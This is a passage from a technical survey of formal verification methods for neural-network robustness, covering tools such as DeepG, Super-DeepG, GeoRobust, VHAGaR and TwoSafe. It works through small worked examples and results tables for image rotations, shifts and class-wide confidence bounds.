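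The third step needs a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the violation can change with the angle. If the violation at the middle of an interval is g, it cannot exceed g plus the Lipschitz constant times half the interval's width anywhere in that interval. DeepG obtains the constant by applying interval arithmetic to the derivatives of the rotation and interpolation formulas. It then uses branch-and-bound, splitting the interval with the highest upper bound on the violation until that bound is within the tolerance of the largest violation found.

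The top right pixel of (0, 1, 0, 0) shows how quickly this converges. With samples at 0° and 20° only, the lower line is 1 − 0.0157θ, with θ in degrees. The violation changes by less than 0.002 per degree. At 10° it is 0.0093, so over the whole range it is at most 0.0093 + 0.002 × 10, or about 0.029. Two halves give a limit of 0.017 and four quarters 0.014. The true maximum is about 0.0093. Lowering the line by 0.014 gives a bound that holds at every angle from 0° to 20°:

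$$x_2(\theta)\ge 0.986-0.0157\,\theta.$$

DeepG passes its lines to DeepPoly, the network verifier of Singh and colleagues, which computes one lower and one upper linear bound for each neuron, layer by layer. The table compares the results with those obtained from intervals. Each row starts from 100 test images and gives the share of the correctly classified ones for which the verifier found a proof.

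| data | transformation | intervals | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | rotation up to ±30° | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST | shift up to ±2 pixels in both directions | 0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 0% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation up to ±10° | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation ±2°, shear ±2% | 0% | 54.2% |

In the third row, 100 random transformations per image produced no misclassification, but the verifier could not prove robustness for 66% of the images. The enclosure or the network verifier may have been too loose, or the random attack may have missed the combinations that cause misclassification.

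DeepG is also more precise because it treats the whole transformation as one function. Balunović and colleagues tried bounding each addition and multiplication separately with linear constraints, which loses some precision at every step. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, they proved 14% of images robust this way, compared with 90% using DeepG and none using intervals.

In the DeepG training experiments, training on shifted MNIST images cut the attack's success rate from 52% to 4% for shifts of up to two pixels, but DeepG could certify only 46.5% of images. Adding adversarial training against pixel noise raised the certified share to 77%. With noise training alone, the attack success rate was still 45.5%. Noise training helps certification because the gap between the true pixel values and their bounds acts like noise on the input.

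On a CIFAR-10 network with 312,000 neurons and 83.8% accuracy, DeepG also certified 91.1% of images for rotations of up to 2° either way, compared with 1.3% for intervals. Computing the lines took an average of 25 seconds per image, and the network verifier took 528 seconds.

### Several lines for each pixel

A single line fits badly where the pixel's value has a peak. In the example of (1, 0, 0, 0) turning by up to 45°, the top left pixel has the value 1 at 0° and falls to 0.396 on both sides. An upper line must clear the peak, so its average over the range is at least 1, which is no better than the limit that applies to any pixel. Two lines that meet at the peak give

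$$x_1\le\min(1-0.0134\,\varphi,\;1+0.0134\,\varphi),$$

which touches the true curve at 0° and at both ends.

Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, compute bounds of this kind. Finding the best set of lines together is hard, so they first fit a single lower and a single upper line, as DeepG does. For the lower bound, they then split the range at the sample furthest below the single upper line and solve one linear program for each side. Each program minimises the line's average distance to the samples on its own side while keeping the line below the samples on both sides. The lower bound is the higher of the two lines at each angle. A branch-and-bound search with Lipschitz constants then computes an upper limit on the largest violation of each line on its own side, and they shift the bound down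 accordingly.

Every line holds over the whole range of angles, so the bounds need no binary variables. Each line is one linear inequality in the pixel value and the angle, and the angle adds one variable. With two lower and two upper lines per pixel, a 784-pixel MNIST image adds 3,136 inequalities. DeepPoly cannot use them all because it allows only one lower and one upper bound per neuron. Batten and colleagues therefore pass them to Venus, whose MILP can include them all.

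They compared one line with two on 50 MNIST images, with a limit of 30 minutes per image. The table shows some of the results, and the numbers after the transformations are the published settings.

| network | transformation | proved: one line | proved: two lines | counterexample: one line | counterexample: two lines | average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 256 | rotation, 5° | 26% | 28% | 74% | 72% | 0.7 → 3.7 |
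| 2 layers of 256 | shear, 0.2 | 20% | 26% | 80% | 74% | 1.2 → 12 |
| 6 layers of 256 | rotation, 15° | 0% | 2% | 12% | 32% | 1,602 → 1,253 |
| 6 layers of 256 | scaling, 1.3 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 78% | 1,404 → 727 |
| convolutional | rotation, 10° | 20% | 48% | 2% | 0% | 1,447 → 1,044 |
| convolutional | shear, 0.2 | 18% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1,548 → 1,044 |
| convolutional | scaling, 1.3 | 0% | 10% | 4% | 4% | 1,750 → 1,663 |
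| convolutional | translation, 0.15 | 0% | 32% | 2% | 0% | 1,767 → 1,397 |

Batten and colleagues report up to 32% more resolved cases. This matches the result for the convolutional network under shear and translation, where the share of proved images rises by 32 percentage points, or 16 of the 50 images. The typical gain is smaller, and it is close to zero on the smallest network, where the ranges are so small that the pixel values are already nearly linear.

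Some counterexamples in this table may be images that the transformation cannot produce. On the two-layer network under shear, the verifier settled every image with either enclosure, but the share with counterexamples fell from 80% to 74% when it used two lines. If both runs used the same 50 images, the verifier proved three images robust with two lines after reporting counterexamples for them with the looser enclosure. Those counterexamples must have been images inside the looser enclosure that no shear produces. The same may be true of some counterexamples for the six-layer network, so the 78% under scaling is not a reliable measure of how often scaling changes its predictions.

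On DeepG's own benchmarks, most of the improvement came from the network verifier. For combined rotation and shear on CIFAR-10, DeepG had certified 54.2% of correctly classified images. Using single lines with the Venus verifier raised this to 65.0%, and using two lines raised it to 66.0%. For MNIST rotations of up to 30° either way, DeepG had certified 87.8%, compared with 90.8% for single lines with Venus and 92.9% for two lines. Both tests split the transformation range into smaller parts, and a single line already fits well on each part.

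### Narrow slices on graphics processors

Batten and colleagues prefer extra lines to extra splitting, because each extra slice of the range needs another run of the network verifier. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, prefer extra splitting, because their system, Super-DeepG, processes each slice very quickly. It computes the same kind of lines as DeepG but without an iterative solver.

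Super-DeepG replaces the linear program with a formula. The best lower line must touch at least one sampled value, because otherwise raising it would reduce the average gap. Super-DeepG therefore computes the best line through each sample and keeps the best one overall. For the Lipschitz correction, it divides the range into equal intervals from the start instead of repeatedly splitting the worst one. A graphics processor can carry out both steps for all pixels at once.

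| data and transformation | slice | certified by both | DeepG (s per image) | Super-DeepG (s per image) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 6° | 86% | 48.38 | 1.14 |
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 1° | 98% | 210.72 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 1° | 65% | 2,389.70 | 7.58 |
| MNIST, shift ±1 pixel in both directions | 0.2 pixel | 98% | 460.93 | 1.34 |

These percentages count all 100 test images, including misclassified ones. The MNIST network in the first two rows classifies 98 of them correctly without rotation, so with slices of 1° the verifier proved every correctly classified image robust to all rotations of up to 30° in either direction. The speed comparison is less fair, because DeepG ran on an older 20-core processor and Super-DeepG on a graphics processor.

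Narrowing the slices helped more here than adding lines. With 6° slices, single lines certified 86% of the MNIST images and Batten and colleagues' method certified 91%. With 1° slices, single lines certified 98%. Cohen and colleagues took the 91% figure from the published results because they could not run that system themselves.

Interval bounds can be competitive if the slices are very narrow and the network suits interval bounds. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) built an interval verifier for graphics processors, fast enough to use during training. According to Cohen and colleagues, it certified 63.2% of images on a CIFAR-10 network trained with the verifier, for rotations of up to 10° either way. It took about one second per image, using 100,000 slices of 0.0002° each. On DeepG's CIFAR-10 network, which had no such training, it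 never certified more than 23%, compared with 65% for Super-DeepG.

On larger images, the share certified is still low. Super-DeepG certified 18% of 100 images from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, for rotations of up to 5° either way, taking 3.73 seconds per image. The network it tested came from the 2024 verification competition and had not been trained for geometric robustness.

Splitting also takes far more computation when several parameters vary together. Sixty slices suffice for one angle, but 60 for each of three parameters make 216,000 combinations, so tight enclosures are still useful. Recent work moves towards such cases. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) addresses homographies, the perspective changes that relate two views of a flat surface and have up to eight parameters. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric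 Transformations* (2025) considers scenes in which several objects undergo different transformations, as they do when a vehicle moves past them. Cohen and colleagues' intended application is detecting runways during landing, but they still have to extend their method from classification to object detection.

### The largest tolerated angle

A certified range of angles gives a lower limit on the smallest rotation that changes an image's predicted class, and a rotated image that the network misclassifies gives an upper limit. With Batten and colleagues' encoding, the solver can minimise the angle directly, as it can for a shift, but the result is only a lower limit because the enclosure also contains images that are not rotations of the original.

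For the four-pixel image (0, 1, 0, 0), the prediction changes when x₂ falls to 0.7, since the top left pixel remains much darker over this range. The earlier bound on x₂, 0.986 − 0.0157θ, reaches 0.7 at 18.2°, so the prediction is safe for every smaller anticlockwise angle. At 20° the network misclassifies the actual rotated image, so the largest tolerated angle lies between 18.2° and 20°. Fitting a new line only to that interval raises the lower limit to 19.0°, which agrees with the exact value to one decimal place. The norm bound of 0.3 guaranteed the prediction only up to 11.9°.

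The upper limit must come from running the network on a rotated image. The image that the solver returns at 18.2° does not provide this limit, because it lies on the edge of the enclosure and the network still classifies the actual image at 18.2° correctly. With a verifier that returns only yes or no, one can certify slices of the angle range outwards from 0° and split the first slice that fails.

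*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) reports averages of such limits for rotation, shift and scaling. Its system, GCERT, represents the transformed images as a chain of straight segments produced by a piecewise-linear network. Measured as intervals, GCERT's pixel ranges were about 40% narrower than DeepG's. Bilinear interpolation produces curves, which straight segments can only approximate, so the precision of the limit depends on how well GCERT's network matches the real transformation.

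### Searching and smoothing

GeoRobust, a tool by Wang, Xu and colleagues for large ImageNet classifiers, searches over the transformation parameters without bounding the pixel values, and needs only the network's outputs. It starts with a box containing all allowed combinations of rotation, shift and scale, and evaluates the network at the centre. It then divides the box into thirds along each axis and continues with the parts that could contain the lowest margin, either because the margin at their centre is low or because they are still large. A graphics processor evaluates many centres at once, so the search takes a few seconds per image for ResNet50.

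If the margin changes continuously with the parameters, GeoRobust eventually comes as close as desired to the worst combination. Any misclassified image it finds is an actual counterexample, so the image's rotation angle is a valid upper limit on the tolerated angle. Proving robustness from the evaluated points would require a guaranteed Lipschitz constant for the network and transformation together, but GeoRobust only estimates this constant from the steepest slope between those points.

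Such an estimate can be too low. In the four-pixel example, the top right pixel darkens by 0.0162 per degree on average between 5° and 10°, but by 0.0175 per degree at 0°. A search that evaluated only 5° and 10° would underestimate the constant. DeepG and the method of Batten and colleagues avoid this problem because they need the constant only for the pixel values, where the formulas give a guaranteed upper bound.

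Randomised smoothing offers a probabilistic guarantee. It builds a new classifier that runs the original network on many randomly transformed copies of the image and returns the most frequent class. If one class wins by a large enough margin, it provably also wins for every transformation up to a certain size. The method estimates the margin from a finite sample, so there is a small, known probability that the certificate is wrong. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so the original network on its own may still fail at a certified angle.

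Smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it does not depend on the number of unstable ReLUs. But Wang, Xu and colleagues note that the smoothing methods available when they wrote could certify only one geometric transformation at a time. A proof from DeepG or Super-DeepG applies more directly than a smoothing guarantee to an aircraft or vehicle that runs the original network once per image, as long as the network is small enough to verify and the system uses the same interpolation rule as the proof.

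## VHAGaR: a class-wide bound for norm perturbations and for transformations

Venus and the rotation verifiers work on one image at a time, so they cannot give the guarantee for all inputs that a sensor contract needs. In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen present VHAGaR, a verifier built to give class-wide guarantees for transformations as well as norm perturbations. The user chooses a perturbation, such as all shifts of one to three pixels, and VHAGaR computes how confident the network must be in a prediction to ensure that the perturbation never changes that prediction.

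### A fixed perturbation and the least sufficient confidence

VHAGaR measures confidence in scores. The class confidence of an input x in class m is the lead of m over its strongest rival:

$$C_m(x)=s_m(x)-\max_{i\ne m}s_i(x).$$

For the four-pixel image (0, 1, 0, 0), the class confidence in "stroke" is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Write P(x, e) for the input x after a perturbation with parameters e, and E for the range of parameters the user allows. The minimal globally robust bound is the smallest δ for which the following holds for every input x:

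$$\text{if}\quad C_m(x)\ge\delta,\quad\text{then}\quad C_m(P(x,e))>0\ \text{ for every } e\in E.$$

The 2017 definition contains the same condition on confidence, because a confidence ratio of α is a lead of ln α in score. Cheng and colleagues fix this lead and search for the largest perturbation the class tolerates, while VHAGaR searches for the smallest lead that withstands every perturbation in a fixed set.

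With k = 1, each bound can be converted into the other. In the four-pixel network, a lead of 0.3 gave "stroke" a maximum perturbation bound of 0.15 in the 1-norm, and a 1-norm range of 0.15 requires a lead of 0.3. At a lead of exactly 0.3, a change of 0.15 can produce a tie, which counts as a failure, so VHAGaR adds the smallest step the computer can represent to the required lead.

Because the range is fixed, the perturbation no longer needs a norm. Suppose every pixel of the four-pixel image may darken by the same amount, up to 0.1. This lowers the stroke score by at most 0.2, so a lead just above 0.2 is enough. The ∞-norm range of 0.1 contains all these darkened images, but it requires a lead of 0.4 because it also lets x₁ rise while x₂ and x₃ fall.

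Even the highest lead the network can give "stroke", 1.3, does not guarantee that an image keeps its class when it is shifted one pixel to the left, with black entering from the right. The image (0, 1, 1, 0) has this lead, and the shift turns it into (1, 0, 0, 0), which the network classifies as "empty".

### Two copies of an unknown image

A MILP solver cannot handle the words "for every input" directly. VHAGaR therefore searches for the most confident input that the perturbation can still push out of its class:

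$$\text{maximise } \delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_m(x)\ge\delta,\quad e\in E,\quad C_m(P(x,e))\le 0.$$

VHAGaR solves one such program for each rival class and takes the largest result. The separate results show how the required confidence varies by rival class. With a black 5 × 5 square near the centre of an MNIST image, a class confidence above 2 guarantees that one network will not reclassify a 5 as a 4, but ruling out a 0 requires a confidence above 13.

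Like the 2017 program, this one contains two copies of the network. VHAGaR is a module of MIPVerify and uses its ReLU constraints. It supports seven kinds of perturbation:

- independent changes to every pixel within an ∞-norm limit
- a brightness change
- a contrast change
- occlusion, which blackens a square
- a patch, a square in which every pixel may change independently up to a limit
- translation by whole pixels
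- rotation by one fixed angle, with bilinear interpolation.

Contrast is harder for VHAGaR than for Venus because the contrast factor multiplies an unknown pixel value, which makes the constraint quadratic. Even on an MNIST network with 20 neurons, the contrast problems ran for the full three hours.

Rotation by a fixed angle is linear, because the angle determines the interpolation weights and each new pixel is a weighted sum of the old ones. If the angle varied, the weights would vary too. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen restrict their implementation to a single angle because of this complexity, so a bound for 10° does not cover 9°. DeepG's lines cannot directly extend the bound to a range of angles, because DeepG fits them to the pixel values of one known image.

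### Dependencies, an attack without a target image, and running bounds

The two copies process related inputs, so many of their neurons are also related. Suppose the perturbation blackens x₃ in the four-pixel network. Because h₂ does not depend on x₃, it has the same value in both copies, and they can share one binary variable for it. This reduces the number of binary variables from four to three. Blackening x₃ can only lower h₁, so the solver can also rule out the case where h₁ is inactive on the original image and active on the perturbed one. The optimum is a lead of 1.0, at the image (0, 0.7, 1, 0).

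VHAGaR passes such relations from layer to layer. If every weighted input to a neuron is at least as large in the first copy as in the second, so is the neuron's output. For shifts and rotations, VHAGaR compares each neuron with the one at the corresponding position after the transformation. If this doesn't establish a relation, it compares the neuron's bounds in the two copies and, if necessary, solves two small MILPs for the largest and smallest difference between the neuron's outputs. The solver can stop as soon as the sign of the difference is known.

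An attack running on graphics processors supplies the solver with starting solutions. Because the solver has to find the image as well as the perturbation, the attack starts from up to 10,000 inputs rather than one given image. These inputs come from a dataset and from random noise, and their class confidences vary widely. The attack adjusts the inputs and their perturbations together, raising the confidence of each original while pushing its perturbed version into the rival class. The successful example with the highest confidence becomes the solver's first incumbent. The solver also starts with a neuron's binary variable at 1 if the neuron is active in more than 95% of the successful examples, and at 0 if it is inactive in more than 95%. These starting values guide the search without excluding any solution.

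The solver is maximising, so the two running bounds swap the roles they had for the maximum perturbation bound. The lower bound comes from an actual input whose class changes, and the upper bound is the guarantee. If the solver stops with a lower bound of 23 and an upper bound of 44, the perturbation can change the class of at least one input with confidence 23, but it cannot change the class of any input with confidence above 44. It remains undecided whether the perturbation can change the class of an input with confidence between those values.

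### Results for noise, shifts and rotations

The experiments used fully connected and convolutional networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 20 to 2,077 neurons. Gurobi had a limit of three hours for each pair of original and rival classes. The average gap between VHAGaR's lower and upper bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, which Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen adapted by adding a binary search over the confidence. VHAGaR was also 130.6 times as fast as Marabou on average.

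Marabou's average upper bounds in the published tables all exceed 100% of the highest confidence the network can reach. Capping them at 100% would shrink Marabou's gap, but the bounds would still guarantee nothing. Marabou's results also conflict with VHAGaR's in three rows. For one patch on the 550-neuron MNIST network, for example, Marabou's average lower bound is 33%, while VHAGaR's average upper bound is 11%. If both averages cover the same pairs of classes, one of the tools must be wrong in these rows.

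The dependencies and the attack together made VHAGaR 78.6 times as fast as its plain MILP, on average over six test problems. The average is this high because of two of them, an occlusion and a patch, where the plain MILP used all three hours and VHAGaR took less than a minute. On the other four, VHAGaR was between two and five times as fast.

The table gives averages over pairs of classes. All confidences are percentages of the highest class confidence the network can reach on any input.

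| network | perturbation | class can change at | guaranteed above | most confident dataset image found to change | most confident dataset image | time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 550 neurons | ∞-norm, 0.05 | 23 | 44 | 12 | 30 | 180 |
| MNIST, 550 | brightening up to 0.1 | 15 | 22 | 4 | 30 | 180 |
| MNIST, 550 | black 5 × 5 square in a corner | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 | 0.8 |
| MNIST, 550 | shift of 1 to 3 pixels on both axes | 93 | 93 | 19 | 30 | 3.8 |
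| MNIST, 550 | rotation by 1° | 71 | 74 | 8 | 30 | 1.4 |
| MNIST, 550 | rotation by 10° | 80 | 81 | 11 | 30 | 1.6 |
| MNIST, 2,077 | shift of 1 to 3 pixels on both axes | 99 | 99 | 25 | 42 | 3.5 |
| MNIST, 2,077 | rotation by 10° | 79 | 79 | 15 | 42 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 550 | shift of 1 to 3 pixels on both axes | 92 | 94 | 17 | 46 | 16.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 550 | rotation by 10° | 89 | 89 | 11 | 46 | 2.1 |

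VHAGaR computed tight bounds for shifts and rotations within minutes, but the bounds are very high. On the smaller MNIST network, the guarantee against a one-degree rotation requires 74% of the maximum confidence, while the most confident image in the dataset reaches only 30%. On average, the guarantee therefore applies to none of the dataset's images. The guarantee for the black square in the corner starts at 9% and applies to many of them. There are no shift or rotation results for CIFAR-10.

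Encoding a brightness change directly gives a stronger guarantee, as it did in the four-pixel network. On an MNIST network with 100 neurons, the guarantee for brightening by up to 0.1 starts at 22% of the maximum confidence, compared with 81% for the ∞-norm range of 0.1, which includes every such change.

The bound's condition applies to the image before the perturbation, but a vehicle receives only the image after it. This makes no difference for norm noise, but a transformation requires the bound for its reverse, so if a camera may brighten its images, the engineer needs the bound for darkening. An occlusion has no inverse, because the blackened pixels could have had any value. The patch perturbation with a limit of 1 covers this case, and for a 5 × 5 square near the centre it raises the required confidence on the 550-neuron network from 20% to 27%.

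### Inputs that no camera would record

The solver searches over every combination of pixel values, most of which look like noise. A bound that depends on such images may have little relevance to images of digits or road signs.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen reply that earlier class-wide methods also include meaningless inputs, and that the definition could be restricted to meaningful ones if a formal description of them existed, which is generally not the case. Until then, they regard the set of all confidently classified inputs as an over-approximation of the meaningful ones. They also compare their guarantees with real images. On average, the confidence at which the guarantee starts is 0.9 times that of the most confident dataset image, or 0.69 times without shifts and rotations.

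The reply is sound for the guarantees, because whatever holds for all inputs holds for the meaningful ones, but it does not help with the counterexamples. For the 10° rotation on the 550-neuron network, the solver found inputs at 80% of the maximum confidence whose class changes, whereas no dataset image above 11% changed class. The inputs that determine the bound are far more confident than any of the 70,000 images in the dataset, and there is no reason to think they look like digits. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen call the high bounds for small shifts and rotations counterintuitive and take them as a reason to compute such bounds, but the high bounds may equally mean that the definition is too strict.

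A guarantee can also hold only because no input meets its condition. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) therefore reports whether any valid input reaches each confidence threshold. On Adult, a dataset of census records, no valid input reached the computed threshold when the perturbation could flip up to four or five bits in each numerical feature, so the guarantee applied to none. VHAGaR's percentages give similar information, since a bound of 99% means the guarantee applies to almost no inputs.

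### Class-wide verification since VHAGaR

The largest recent advance covers independent changes to each input, but not spatial transformations. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) presents TwoSafe, which checks whether the guarantee holds for a fixed perturbation size and a fixed required confidence. Confidence here is the softmax probability of the predicted class.

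TwoSafe encloses all pairs of nearby inputs in one set and pushes that set through the network. For a pixel between 0 and 1 and a perturbation of at most 0.1, it writes the two values as

$$x=0.5+0.45a+0.05b,\qquad y=0.5+0.45a+0.05c,$$

where a, b and c each lie between −1 and 1. The shared term moves both values together, and the separate terms let them differ by up to 0.1. These formulas produce exactly the pairs that the definition allows. TwoSafe also tracks the difference between the two runs through every layer, which is tighter than subtracting two separately computed ranges. If the proof fails, it halves the range of a, b or c and tries again. Cutting the pixel range itself at 0.5 would lose pairs such as 0.48 and 0.52.

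Athavale and colleagues also propose a weaker guarantee, which they call symmetric, that counts a change of class as a failure only if the network is confident in both predictions. In the four-pixel network with a 1-norm range of 0.15, this halves the required lead from 0.3 to 0.15, because a failure now requires the score to fall from a lead of 0.15 for "stroke" to a lead of 0.15 for "empty". The table shows the lowest confidence at which TwoSafe proved each guarantee within two hours.

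| network | ReLUs | inputs | largest change per input | original guarantee | symmetric guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| particle classifier at CERN | 80 | 16 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| activity recognition | 500 | 561 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| activity recognition | 500 | 561 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

The symmetric guarantee suits a system that hands uncertain cases to a person. It is too weak for the sensor contract, because the network could confidently classify a sensor reading when it would have put the true input, with low confidence, in another class. The perturbations are also very small, since the activity network's inputs run from −1 to 1 and 0.001 is only 0.05% of that range. Athavale and colleagues describe existing global verifiers as limited to tens of neurons, overlooking VHAGaR's results on 2,077 neurons. They also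 compare TwoSafe only with their own earlier tool.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) applies branch-and-bound to (ε, δ)-global robustness, a property without a confidence condition. It usually requires any two inputs at most ε apart to have outputs at most δ apart. This limit also gives a safe lead, but a looser one. If we know only that each score in the four-pixel network changes by at most 0.3, then only leads above 0.6 are certain to survive, because the limit allows the score of "empty" to change too, although it never does.

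Other researchers build the check into the classifier. What they call a globally robust network includes a function that certifies each output as it is produced, usually from a limit on how fast the scores can change. This resembles the run-time confidence check in the sensor contract, and it depends on the function being correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) shows that earlier implementations can issue false certificates that an attacker could exploit, partly because they use approximations, such as power iteration, that do not guarantee a safe limit. Tobler, Syeda and Murray wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved the code correct.
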